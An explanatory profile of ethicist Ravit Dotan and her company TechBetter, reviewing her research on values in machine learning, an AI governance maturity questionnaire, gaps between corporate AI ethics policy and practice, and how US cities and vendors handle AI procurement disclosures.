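# Ravit Dotan's TechBetter: Advice and Teaching on Responsible AI

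## Who is Ravit Dotan, and what does TechBetter offer?

Ravit Dotan is a philosopher who advises organisations on AI and teaches people to use it. She works through TechBetter, a company she founded and runs, and writes a newsletter called The AI Treasure Chest. Her field is called "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", terms she uses almost interchangeably. Responsible AI means choosing, building and using AI in ways that keep harm to people and society low. AI governance is the organisational side of this work. It consists of the policies, roles and routines by which a company or public body decides how to build, buy and use AI. Much of Dotan's recent teaching is about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text, images or other content on request.

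### From physics to machine learning

Dotan described her career on the podcast Humans of AI in late 2023. Her first job was in tech, and one of her first employers was an AI company, but she was there for the money. She wanted to be a scientist and began a degree in physics and chemistry, then realized that her real question was why scientific reasoning should count as good reasoning, so she moved to philosophy. She has a doctorate in philosophy from UC Berkeley, where she studied the role of values in science.

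The history of that subject explains most of what she did next. By her account, philosophers of science in the early twentieth century held that good science is value-free. Scientists produce objective results, and politicians decide what to do with them. The discipline abandoned this view over the following decades, and by the time Dotan arrived, philosophers were debating how to handle values in science well rather than whether they belong there. She likes to compare values to kitchen knives, which are dangerous when used carelessly but hard to cook without.

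Then she heard the same view again from engineers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data. They said their work was just maths, and that anyone who wanted to talk about values should find an ethicist. Dotan thought this view was false of machine learning for the same reasons it had been false of physics.

In an interview on another podcast, Pondering AI's *Reframing Responsible AI with Ravit Dotan*, she made the argument in two steps. First, preferring a model because it is more accurate is a value judgment, since there are other reasons to prefer a model, such as its benefits to society. Second, to measure accuracy, someone has to decide which data to test on and what counts as a correct answer. Different decisions suit different people, and an engineer may make them without noticing.

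Dotan first tried to show this for machine learning in a theoretical paper, *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019), which examined the values of the discipline rather than those of any single program. She and Milli argued that researchers organise their work around "model-types", broad families of technique such as deep learning, and that social and political values help decide which family becomes dominant. Deep learning was their case study. The evidence for the wider claim came three years later, in a study with a larger team.

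### What a hundred influential papers valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines what the field's most influential researchers present as good about their own work. Dotan was one of six authors, who contributed equally. They studied the 100 most cited papers from two prestigious conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Highly cited papers were suitable because they show what the research community rewards and shape what it does next.

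The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper line by line and marked every value presented as a merit in a sentence. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences. They used a definition of "value" borrowed from philosophy of science, which covers any property that people consider desirable in a thing of that kind, such as speed in an antelope, so both fairness and running fast on a computer can be values.

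To avoid finding only what they expected, they built the list of values in stages. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would notice any that appeared. They then worked through ten randomly chosen papers together, adding new values as they found them, before going on to the full set. The finished list has 59 values. Separately, they graded each paper on how well it connected its project to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm, and recorded who employed and funded its authors.

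Six values dominated:

| Value | Share of papers that uphold it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most of them, 68%, did not mention any need in society, while 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% explained it somewhat, and 4% made a rigorous case. One paper discussed possible negative effects and one mentioned them in passing. The other 98 did not mention them, including papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

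Dotan's own retellings are less precise than this. On Pondering AI she misremembered the title, said "robustness" where the paper has "generalization", and said that nothing related to social impact was mentioned. About a third of the papers did name some social need, but they mostly lacked an argument that the research would meet it.

The paper's most contested claim is that the dominant values, as researchers currently define them, favour organisations that are already powerful. Birhane and colleagues argue this for each value in turn. Researchers usually measure performance as the share of correct answers across a dataset, with every example weighted equally, so a model can score well while failing a small group of people. They also tend to take very large datasets for granted, which helps whoever can afford to collect and process them. Valuing generalization favours a single model that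 works everywhere over one that fits a particular place or community.

In the papers that valued efficiency, it mostly meant being able to run something bigger on the same budget, although the word suggests thrift. Only 15% of them valued needing few resources, and no paper offered evidence that efficiency would help people with little computing power.

The study also presents figures on who wrote the papers, alongside these readings. Between 2008/09 and 2018/19, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with an author from a big technology firm from 13% to 47%. Of the 2018/19 papers, 79% had corporate ties through funding or an author's employment.

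The counts are solid. Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences. A stricter statistic, which allows for agreement by luck, was only moderate, at 0.45 for the values in each paper. The coding of any one paper is therefore less certain than the overall ranking, on which the annotators agreed closely. Linking the counts to power requires interpretation. Small laboratories also want accurate models, and the authors describe the growing presence of companies as "consistent with" a field that centralises power, which is a weaker claim than that one caused the other. The study is good evidence that machine learning was not value-free, but its sample stops in 2019, before NeurIPS began requiring authors to write about the broader impact of their work and well before ChatGPT, so it is much weaker evidence of what the field values now.

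The study won a Distinguished Paper award in 2022 from FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to *Ravit Dotan, PhD*, a speaker page from the Boston public broadcaster GBH.

### Into industry

By then Dotan was losing interest in proving that values are always present. She reasoned that if they are, the useful question is how to manage them, and the people doing that were in companies. She told Humans of AI that she no longer wanted to write papers about what people could theoretically do.

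She continued to do some research. In an undated interview with Ryan Collins, who runs a site for people leaving academia, she said her goal was to make all AI responsible, which meant working in business, universities and non-profits at once. At the time she was vice-president of responsible AI at the startup Mission Control and "responsible AI advocate" at Bria, a generative AI startup, and also did some consulting. She was still working with Bria in late 2023. Her affiliation in the 2022 study is the Center for Philosophy of Science at the University of Pittsburgh, and GBH later described her as co-founder and director of the university's Collaborative AI Responsibility Lab.

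TechBetter was in business by 2023, when the European Commission's *Ravit Dotan* page listed her as TechBetter's founder and chief executive for a forum on workplace algorithms. *Ravit Dotan, AIGP*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists her on the board that developed its exam for AI governance professionals in 2024 and 2025. Stackforce's *Ravit Dotan, PhD*, a weaker source because it is a copied career profile, lists two advisory roles from December 2024 to April 2025, one on a committee advising the US General Services Administration on buying AI and the other advising the software company SAS. Kimberly Nevala, who interviewed Dotan on Pondering AI, is also an adviser at SAS, a connection that listeners may want to keep in mind.

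### What TechBetter offers

Advice is the oldest part of the business. The European Commission page lists technology companies, investors, and procurement professionals, who buy products on an organisation's behalf, as clients. Regulation is one way to make companies behave, but Dotan told Humans of AI that she was also "following the money", which is why she advises investors and buyers. Venture capital funds and public buyers decide which AI companies get paid. Many of them would like to choose responsibly, but they have even less guidance than the companies do.

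When she advises companies, Dotan starts with the business model. She thinks AI ethics work that is separate from revenue is "nice to have", and that something urgent will always take priority over it. In a startup of up to about 50 people, she thinks the chief executive has to lead the effort. In a larger firm, it might begin with engineers, the privacy team, or sales staff, who are often the first to hear customers' concerns. She has also done research to support her consulting, including a questionnaire for rating an organisation's AI governance, interviews on the gap between what companies say and what they do, and studies of how local governments buy AI.

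Dotan also runs workshops. In late 2022 the Israel Data Science Initiative (2022) advertised one on AI in financial technology, held in person in Tel Aviv the following January. It was for anyone in the Israeli industry whose job involved AI, from engineers and risk officers to marketing staff, and was to cover both the risks to a company and how to address them. In October 2024 she launched a teaching game, the AI Ethics Game, in which the user plays an AI ethicist and a generative AI system provides the role-play. She includes it in *Guardrails*, a topic page of her newsletter that gathers posts on managing AI risk.

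By September 2025 the home page of Dotan's *The AI Treasure Chest* advertised two services: workshops built around AI Ethics Games, and an email course on writing with AI while still sounding like oneself. It gave no prices. That same month she finished the third pilot of a longer course on what she calls the chef approach, in which a person designs the work and gives AI only chosen parts of it. She also mentions in her post *Introducing: The Chef Approach to AI* that she builds AI tools for clients, so her consulting now includes building as well as reviewing.

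The newsletter is the easiest part to access and the only one with clear signs of activity in 2026. It mixes free and paid issues. Many are practical guides to tasks such as keeping personal data away from ChatGPT, testing a chatbot for bias, and turning off Google's record of one's activity. Others summarise laws or research, and one series combines the European Union's AI Act and the US government's voluntary guidance on AI risk into one set of twelve questions. The newsletter had reached 69 issues by mid-2026, according to *The AI Treasure Chest*, a listing on the newsletter-tracking site Reletter. Reletter lists it as weekly, but the dates of its latest issues show a gap of about half a year before May 2026. One of the five most recent issues was for paying subscribers only.

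It is hard to say how many people read it, because Reletter shows subscriber numbers only to paying customers. Speaker agencies quote large LinkedIn follower counts for Dotan, but the counts are undated and the agencies are selling bookings. Her official biographies mention interviews in the New York Times, the Financial Times and CNBC, which show that journalists consult her but not how large her regular audience is.

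### Adopting AI "the right way"

The newsletter's tagline is "Adopt AI the right way", which Dotan has also used as her LinkedIn headline. She began by criticising the field, and on Pondering AI she explained why she deliberately changed her pitch. Large companies tend to set up an ethics team to approve or block what the product teams want to build. The product teams come to see the ethics staff as red tape and look for ways round them, and everyone concludes that responsibility stifles innovation. Dotan thinks the delays come instead from having the ethics team approve or block work at the end of the process. She argues that if the whole organisation shared the aim of adopting AI properly, the teams would not be on opposing sides.

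She goes further and suggests that governance can speed up adoption, because many businesses hold back when they do not know how to deal with the risks. She offers little evidence for this. She recalled a US Census survey in which, in every state except Washington, fewer than one business in ten had adopted AI, and guessed that worry was the reason. Adoption would also be low if most businesses had not found a use for the tools. The claim also suits her commercially, because she earns her living from organisations that want to adopt AI, though that does not make it wrong.

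For Dotan, adopting AI "the right way" can include deciding not to use it, because she emphasises the purpose it would serve. She complains that her field produces generic lists of risks and neglects the plainer question of what people should use AI for. Summarising a text in a field one already knows carries little risk, but a companion chatbot can carry a great deal, and she cites a suicide linked to Character.AI, a service that offers such chatbots. She does not think people need a new morality to tell the difference. Most students could cheat in an exam and choose not to, and she sees no reason for that norm to lapse because the cheating now involves a chatbot.

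Her latest work applies the idea to people already hurt by AI adoption. In *Can translators rebuild their field with AI?*, Dotan (2026) announced a project with FIT Europe, an umbrella body for 58 European translators' associations. Machine translation was putting pressure on the profession long before ChatGPT, and by her account many translators are now thinking of leaving it. The project aims to find a way of working with AI that would give them a reason to stay.

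## How does she judge whether an organisation's AI ethics is real?

### Knowledge, workflow and oversight

*Knowledge, Workflow, Oversight* (Dotan, 2023) divides the work of a responsible AI company into three parts. Knowledge means finding out how the company's AI could affect people, society and the environment, with help from people outside the team. Workflow means acting on that knowledge in every department, including sales and human resources. Oversight means holding the company to account, for example through a named person in charge, a safe way for staff to report concerns, and outside audits.

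She expects different things from companies at different stages. Two founders with no employees can cover much of the knowledge part by discussing the risks and agreeing what they will never build. A large company needs written principles and minimum thresholds. If a startup runs on a to-do list in a shared document, ethics belongs on that list. Beginners do these things sporadically, while advanced companies do them systematically.

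Her example was her own work at Bria, the image-generation startup. *A Case Study* (Dotan, 2023) describes this work, which began in May 2022 and included a workshop for all of the company's roughly 20 employees on the worst thing its technology could lead to and what excelling at AI ethics would mean. The company then decided not to generate videos of people speaking, to mark its images as synthetic in the file properties, and to aim its platform at businesses rather than individuals. Department heads wrote their own plans. The engineering plan called for an ethics review of every new feature before development and another before release.

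The case, told by the person who led the work, shows what a small company can set up in about a year, but not whether the product improved. Much of the article describes plans. Staff were still reviewing the test data for diversity, and the company had not yet chosen its measures of bias. Dotan lists no outside audit among Bria's oversight arrangements, although her framework recommends one.

### A questionnaire built on the NIST framework

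In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) proposed a maturity model, a questionnaire with scoring rules that rates how developed an organisation's practices are. They were responding to a gap Dotan and other co-authors found in companies' public disclosures for 2022. Of the large companies, 76% reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy on the subject, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. The figures count only what companies disclosed, so a company with a private incident log would count as having none.

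Maturity models for AI ethics already existed, many of them from technology and consulting firms. Dotan and colleagues objected that these models are built around a single path to good governance. Microsoft's model puts support from senior management at the last stage. That may suit Microsoft, but in a small company the founder usually starts the effort. Salesforce's begins with written policy, which many startups produce late. The team also thought companies lobbying over AI regulation should not define good governance.

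They took their definition from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance. It groups its recommendations into four "pillars":

- Map: learn what the system's risks and benefits are.
- Measure: test how large the risks are.
- Manage: act to reduce them.
- Govern: organise all this across the company.

NIST gives no method for judging how far a company has progressed, and the questionnaire provides one. The team considered using the European Union's AI Act instead, but decided against it because many of its duties apply only to high-risk systems and because they did not want companies to treat maturity as a compliance checklist.

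Dotan returned to the Act in August 2024 with a white paper that joined it to the NIST framework, and again in November with her twelve questions. Companies may ignore the framework, but the Act is binding, sorts uses of AI by risk and bans those it treats as unacceptable, as *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The law has come under pressure since Dotan wrote her guide. The Omnibus agenda is a European Commission programme to simplify its digital rules, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. Anyone using the 2024 guide should check its legal content against the current text of the Act.

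The maturity questionnaire covers nine topics, divided into 60 statements according to the paper, though its appendix lists 59. Of those 59, 14 apply from the planning stage, another 35 once a company starts collecting data and building a model, and the last ten after release. Each statement describes something a company does, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system". The team avoided claims like "our AI systems are fair" because nobody could check them. An evaluator with little time can score the nine topics instead of every statement, and rate the organisation as a whole instead of each system.

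Evaluators must support every score with evidence. They might cite a company document and say how detailed it is, or draw on first-hand knowledge of how staff do the work. They must also distinguish a lack of evidence that a company does something from evidence that it does not.

### Working out a score

The evaluator grades each statement low, medium or high on three measures. Coverage is the extent to which the company does what NIST recommends. Robustness combines six ideals: the work is regular, follows company-wide policies, has trained people, has enough resources, adapts to change, and involves senior management and all the main business units. Input diversity is the extent to which the company draws on different kinds of people, inside and outside the company. A low grade is worth one point, a medium two and a high three, and the total determines a score from 1 to 5.

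| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

An invented company that sells software for ranking job applicants can illustrate how the statement about bias is scored. Before each release, its data scientists test the rankings for gaps by sex, age, ethnicity and disability, and write up the results. That earns a high grade for coverage, if covering a single statement means doing everything it describes (the paper explains the measure mainly for whole topics). The company has no policy on these tests and senior managers never see the results, so robustness is medium. Only engineers choose what to test, so input diversity is low. The three grades total six points, which gives a score of 3. If the company began consulting recruiters, rejected applicants and disability groups, its input diversity could rise to high, which would bring the total to eight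 and the score to 4.

Dotan and colleagues scored OpenAI and Duolingo on measuring risk as examples, using one public document from each company. OpenAI's safety statement of April 2023, about 1,200 words long, covered performance and privacy but left out fairness and intellectual property. They graded it low on all three measures, for a score of 1. Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test covered most of NIST's risk areas in some detail but had little about consulting outsiders, and scored 3.

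These scores are about the documents. Duolingo's document describes what its staff should do, and the team noted that it did not indicate how the standards fitted into daily work. The example also mentions a four-point scale of agreement, which conflicts with the five-point scale in the rest of the paper. Dotan lists a separate case study of Duolingo in *My papers*, dated September 2024.

Evaluators can then average the scores by NIST pillar or by issue, such as privacy or fairness. The pattern across pillars is the most useful result for judging whether a company's ethics is real. A company that scores high on Govern and low on the other pillars may have policies that nobody carries out. High scores on Govern and Manage with low ones on Map and Measure suggest that the company is acting on risks it has not studied. Averages can mislead, because careful work on privacy can offset neglect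 of security within the same pillar.

### Has anyone validated the model?

The published evidence does not validate this method. Dotan and colleagues call their paper a foundation and leave systematic testing for later. They tried drafts on startup leaders, investors and AI ethics experts they could easily reach (a convenience sample), including NIST staff who had worked on the framework. They also warned that evaluators were likely to differ widely in what evidence they accepted and how they graded it.

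The next step was a hackathon with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people working on responsible technology. According to All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024), 250 people registered, and the 180 who took part submitted 54 evaluations. Participants rated either their own employer, using inside information, or any other company, using public information. The organisers used the evaluations and the participants' comments to improve the model.

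The turnout shows that people outside the team could use the questionnaire. But the paper gives no figure for how closely two people's scores for the same company would agree, although Dotan's earlier study of machine learning papers reported agreement of this kind. Dotan and colleagues regard some subjectivity as a virtue because the written reasons matter more to them than the score. That is reasonable for a company reviewing itself, but less helpful to an investor comparing two companies that different people have scored.

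There is also no evidence that companies with high scores do less harm. The team left results out of the scoring, partly because the meaning of fairness depends on the setting and they wanted organisations to define it for themselves. They accept the risk that a company could learn to score well while its products stay harmful.

Other groups have built similar tools with a broader evidence base. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025) draws its 24 dimensions from interviews and design sessions with 90 experts, and *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) applied another model in a survey of 1,000 organisations. GSMA (2024), the trade body for mobile operators, included Dotan's tool in a comparison of frameworks when drawing up its own. TechBetter also teaches with the tool in its *Responsible AI Governance Workshop*, where participants evaluate their own products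 or vendors and compete for prizes.

### Saying and doing

Dotan and her co-authors have also studied how the gap between policy and practice arises, in a qualitative study with 32 participants. She described the findings on Pondering AI in 2025. The study's central concept is decoupling, a term from organisational research for a gap between what an organisation says and what it does.

Decoupling overlaps with "ethics washing", the phrase *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) uses for ethics that serves a company's reputation without constraining its decisions. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) adds that publishing principles becomes ethics washing only when the company fails to turn them into regular practice. Dotan uses decoupling more broadly, to include companies that do ethics work but say nothing about it.

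| | The company acts | The company does not act |
|---|---|---|
| It makes commitments | The ideal | Ethics washing, or a policy that never took hold |
| It makes none | Good work that can easily lapse | No gap, and no effort |

The large companies in the study usually worked from the top down. They put someone in charge, wrote a policy with further policies beneath it, and required a form or a committee's approval for each new feature. Staff who found this too burdensome avoided it, for instance by passing off a new feature as part of an old one. Some companies produced such elaborate frameworks that they became afraid to adopt AI at all. In others, the person responsible for the policy could not tell Dotan how its implementation was going.

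Small companies tended to have the opposite gap. They avoided formal policies because they wanted to change quickly, so good habits could disappear as the company grew. Some did practise ethics washing, and more knowingly than the large ones. Employees told Dotan that their company did not follow its own AI ethics document, and in one extreme case the company had written the document purely for show. She suggested that small firms have a commercial motive, because they can compete with larger rivals by promising clients more responsible AI.

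Dotan warned against generalising from 32 people. The contrast over deceit is particularly uncertain, since employees of large companies may have been more guarded with a researcher. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports further evidence of the gap, from a study by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson of the firms behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They compared the firms' websites and technical documents with their chatbots and found a marked difference between what the firms said about responsible AI and what they did.

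### Her advice, and whether ethics teams slow innovation

Dotan's main advice is to start small. She has seen large frameworks collapse, including some she worked on as a consultant, and she suggests that once an organisation has written a framework, people may feel they have done their good deed. She would begin with the few teams that care most or face the most relevant risks, build processes that help them, and extend those processes later. She calls this a hypothesis. The successes it is based on were more common in small companies, and may have been due to the companies' size.

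She also wants to involve leadership and HR, because engineers cannot fix problems unless the organisation gives them room to. At one company workshop on responsible AI, the facilitator, who worked in HR, was surprised to hear that the subject applied to her too. Dotan was planning to study whether companies implement more responsible AI practices when staff see their leaders as more ethical. The study would use an established questionnaire with items such as whether a manager often asks what the right thing to do is.

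She thinks companies should measure decoupling and aim to reduce it, but she did not say how. Comparing a company's Govern score in her maturity model with its scores for the other three pillars could give a rough measure.

All this depends on her view that ethics teams slow innovation only because companies make them gatekeepers. Research supports part of this view. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Their colleagues mostly approved of their goals, but the companies had not changed their own practices, so the ethics staff had to rely on persuasion and diplomacy. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI wrote in a summary, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), that the teams lacked resources and authority.

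These teams were badly placed, but they hardly slowed anything down. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research reports that companies often released products despite ethical concerns. Dotan made a similar point in November 2025 on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, arguing that companies had moved AI ethics into separate teams without power or resources, and that incentives discouraged engineers from raising concerns. A team can be both a nuisance and powerless if its forms are compulsory but nobody acts on its objections. In that case, moving the team will not be enough, and someone also needs the authority to delay a product.

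None of these studies compares how quickly companies release products under different arrangements, so the claim about innovation remains untested. It is also too sweeping, because Bria gave up talking videos and a market of individual customers, and a company loses something by accepting limits like those wherever its ethics staff are placed.

Her preferred pitch, adopting AI "the right way", risks narrowing what ethics covers. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that ethics staff could make headway with product teams by presenting their work as quality assurance or preparation for regulation, but that the resulting ethics had little to offer on moral questions outside those two areas. Dotan's insistence on asking whether a use is worth pursuing at all partly guards against this, provided that the answer can be no.

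### Startups without policies

On Pondering AI, Dotan said it would be a mistake to expect a startup to have the policies of a large company. Founders had complained to her that this expectation was unfair, since they did the work, and she saw their point. A startup raised the same worry while she and her colleagues were developing the maturity model, and they designed it partly in response. A small company can start with strong scores for Map, Measure and Manage and improve on Govern later.

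The scoring only partly achieves this. Of the 59 statements, 27 call for the company to document something, and another calls for written policies and guidelines. Company-wide policy is also one of the six ideals behind robustness, so lacking one can lower a startup's score on any statement. The penalty for lacking a policy may be small. A ten-person company that tests for bias at every release and consults widely might drop from high to medium on robustness, and so from 5 to 4. It could lose much more on the statements about documentation.

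Dotan accepts that there is good reason to put some of this in writing, because unrecorded habits are easily lost when a company grows or the person who cared about them leaves. A fair evaluator could treat a startup's low Govern score as a warning about its future and judge its present conduct by the other pillars. This works best for someone inside the company, because first-hand knowledge counts as evidence under the model. An investor or customer relying on public documents cannot distinguish a startup that does the work without documenting it publicly from one that does nothing.

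## What should governments expect AI vendors to disclose?

A local government buying AI is usually in the position of that outside customer. Few cities build their own systems, so most depend on what the seller chooses to tell them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites a US senator's statement that federal agencies bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. It also cites estimates that the share is even higher in states and cities. Procurement, the process of buying from outside vendors, is therefore a good time to set conditions. A government can turn a product down, ask for changes or write duties into the contract without waiting for a new law. Dotan has co-authored two studies of how this works in practice with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

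### How AI slips past the purchasing rules

For the first study, the team interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities used AI from vendors, for jobs such as translation, reading licence plates and routing school buses. Five could not develop their own.

The rules these employees work under are decades old and cover pencils and school buses as well as software. In a full purchase, the city publishes what it needs, vendors send proposals, staff score them, and the winner negotiates a contract. The city can ask about errors or bias at each stage. But many AI tools skip these stages because cities let employees buy anything below a set price at their own discretion, often with a government payment card. One procurement director explained that the thresholds use price to sort purchases by risk. But price is a poor guide to the risks of AI.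 For example, an employee in one city used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper consent process for collecting data and could have exposed residents' information.

Cities can also acquire AI without the usual procurement review. A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without reopening its terms, and vendors add AI features to software that a city already pays for. Gifts can escape review too. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the New Orleans police used predictive policing software donated by Palantir. Because the software was a gift, the city's usual checks did not apply, and key officials and council members did not know the partnership existed.

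The cities study concludes that most AI reaches government by routes like these, though this is an informed impression because the team did not count purchases. Kim and Kesari (2026) offer some support from state contracts in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They report that more than four in five contracts in a dataset of over 600 came through a single cooperative platform, where one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. Three of the seven cities in the cities study had responded to these routes by creating a separate AI review, which can also cover free and low-cost tools.

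Many of the staff wanted help knowing what to ask. In one chatbot purchase, nobody had talked to the vendor about the risk of the chatbot giving false answers. Others asked good questions but could not interpret the replies. A privacy specialist wondered how anyone could tell whether a reported R-squared, a statistic for how well a model fits its data, was good enough. Employees wanted clear thresholds, and several wanted an independent body to vet products for them.

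Reviewers also wanted more leverage over vendors. Vendors had refused to tell them whether city data would train the vendor's models, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups, often citing intellectual property. One IT director called off a purchase when a vendor answered a basic question about performance with "proprietary", which her city's policy deemed unacceptable. Reviewers elsewhere had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

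The sample leaned towards large cities, which probably cope better than most, and included no vendors. The second study heard from both sides.

### What vendors wrote on the form

San José also met this reluctance when its staff asked companies about privacy and data use, and other agencies had the same trouble, according to City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that by April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, and that San José's council had approved making it an independent non-profit.

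The GovAI Coalition's best-known product is the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their AI systems to local governments. The template, *FactSheet for AI Systems*, asks what data the vendor used to train the system and whether it obtained all of it legally. It also asks how well the system performs, when it performs badly, what biases it has, and whether the agency can read any study of its accuracy or bias. Vendors that join the coalition's registry pledge to complete the form for every AI system they intend to sell to government and to keep it up to date.

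Dotan and three co-authors examined what this produces in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analysed 39 completed FactSheets, each with answers to 23 open questions. Two researchers scored the forms in four categories with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. A score of 1 means minimal disclosure, 2 partial and 3 substantive.

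| Category | Scores across the 39 forms |
|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 scored 3 |
| Governance | Most scored 1 |
| Training data | 22 scored 1, and 10 scored 2 |
| Evaluation and testing | 21 or 22 scored 1, and none scored 3 |

The paper gives both figures for evaluation. It gives no separate count for governance, only a figure of 22 that seems to apply to all three weak categories.

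In TechBetter's *New research*, her newsletter's summary of the study, Dotan highlights one vendor's answer that its chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". A buyer learns almost nothing from this, because the vendor does not say what share of answers were correct, which questions it tested, or who decided what was correct, and satisfied customers may not have noticed the mistakes. The answer scored 1. Another vendor of an internal chatbot defined precision as answering correctly and to the point, and reported 79.5% against a target of 90%. That answer scored 2 because the vendor still did not explain how it ran the test, but an agency could work out that roughly one answer in five falls short and decide whether that is acceptable for its staff.

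Answers about training data were similar. One vendor reported using "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Vendors that gave better answers named a type of source, such as old project files from city permitting departments for a permit-review tool, but rarely said which cities the files came from.

These scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the answers were true, so even a complete form could hide decoupling. The rubric was not designed for this form, and the researchers had to decide which questions counted towards which category. They report high agreement in their first round of scoring but give no figure for it. Still, the main result hardly depends on fine judgments, since more than half the forms contained no performance results.

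### Three purposes for one form

The interviews help explain the poor answers. Agencies and vendors wanted to use the FactSheet for three different purposes, and a form that suits one purpose may work poorly for another.

One purpose of disclosure is to assess quality. The coalition had this purpose in mind and wanted evidence that a system would suit an agency and be safe to use. Agency staff asked for facts about training data and bias, and most of the vendors said they favoured more rigorous evaluation because it would set good products apart. When the forms don't provide this evidence, agencies fall back on general security certificates, which do not cover bias or a model's behaviour.

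Vendors also saw the form as marketing. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where potential customers may first learn of a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Some vendors used the performance section to advertise benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. Buyers may well care about the time saved, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reports. Not every official objected to the marketing focus. One finance specialist did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

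The last purpose is to build a working relationship. An agency employee described a vendor that gave imperfect answers because it "felt safe" and knew the form was not a trap. The agency and the vendor could then work together on improving the system. Kuehnert and colleagues think the form serves this purpose better than its others. They think an agency should respond to a vague answer with follow-up questions. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through human review, for example, the agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they check.

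Dotan's summary is blunter than the paper, recommending such forms as conversation starters and ruling them out for compliance, marketing and quality assessment. Agencies should not expect vendors to disclose everything at the outset, but vendors should write enough to show that they could hold a serious conversation later. The paper also recommends independent audits, trial runs and testing alongside the form, and advises the coalition not to base any quality certification on FactSheets alone. Without those other checks, Dotan's advice would leave nobody assessing quality.

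### Should the first form ask for less?

One reason for governments to be patient with vendors is that public-records laws could put vendors' answers in competitors' hands. Vendors assume that whatever they send a government may become public, and one complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act. They also worry about revealing trade secrets, since they regard their prompts and fine-tuning methods as their competitive edge. Many build on larger companies' models, such as GPT-4, and cannot describe training data they have never seen. Dotan adds that demanding full disclosure can overwhelm a small business.

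These are good reasons for leaving out training methods, but much weaker ones for leaving out test results. A vendor can report how often its chatbot is wrong without revealing how the chatbot works, and it can test its own product even if another company trained the underlying model. Publishing the error rate could embarrass the vendor or lose it the sale, but the buyer most needs to know the rate when it is bad enough to do either.

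A bigger difficulty is that if disclosure improves as a relationship grows, some of it may arrive after the contract is signed, when the government can do least with it. Kim and Kesari argue that governments lose most of their chance to negotiate once they sign, and the average state AI contract in their data ran for seven years. They cite Michigan, where a fraud-detection system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people between 2013 and 2015 under a contract with no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent audits. They would require vendors to complete a fact sheet before winning or renewing a contract. In the earlier cities study, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to after harms appeared, and one city found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

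Relationships could also favour vendors an agency already knows, because a familiar company gets the benefit of the doubt for a thin answer that may keep a newcomer from getting a meeting. Cities standardised their purchasing partly to prevent corruption, and informal trust is in tension with that aim. Kim and Kesari also reverse the argument about small firms, saying that clear written requirements help companies without a government-affairs team. Neither side has tested its claim. Kuehnert and colleagues planned to ask vendors how long the form takes and whether such requirements discourage them from bidding, but the paper does not report the answers.

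The approach still requires expertise. Someone at the agency has to think of the follow-up questions, and many employees in the first study said they could not do that. A small city might get more from a form that vendors must answer with a number than from an open-ended conversation with a sales team. Almost any vague answer can start a conversation, so the standard needs a minimum requirement, which neither the paper nor Dotan's summary specifies.

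The central claim, that a gentle start leads to fuller disclosure later, is a hypothesis. The study analysed forms submitted by October 2025 and did not follow any purchase from the form to the contract and beyond. Its evidence about later disclosure is what interviewees recalled, and they came from organisations involved with the coalition, which were probably more open than most. The researchers also worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders. The paper does not report a comparison between the public forms and the restricted-access ones among the 39, which might have shown whether publicity makes vendors more guarded.

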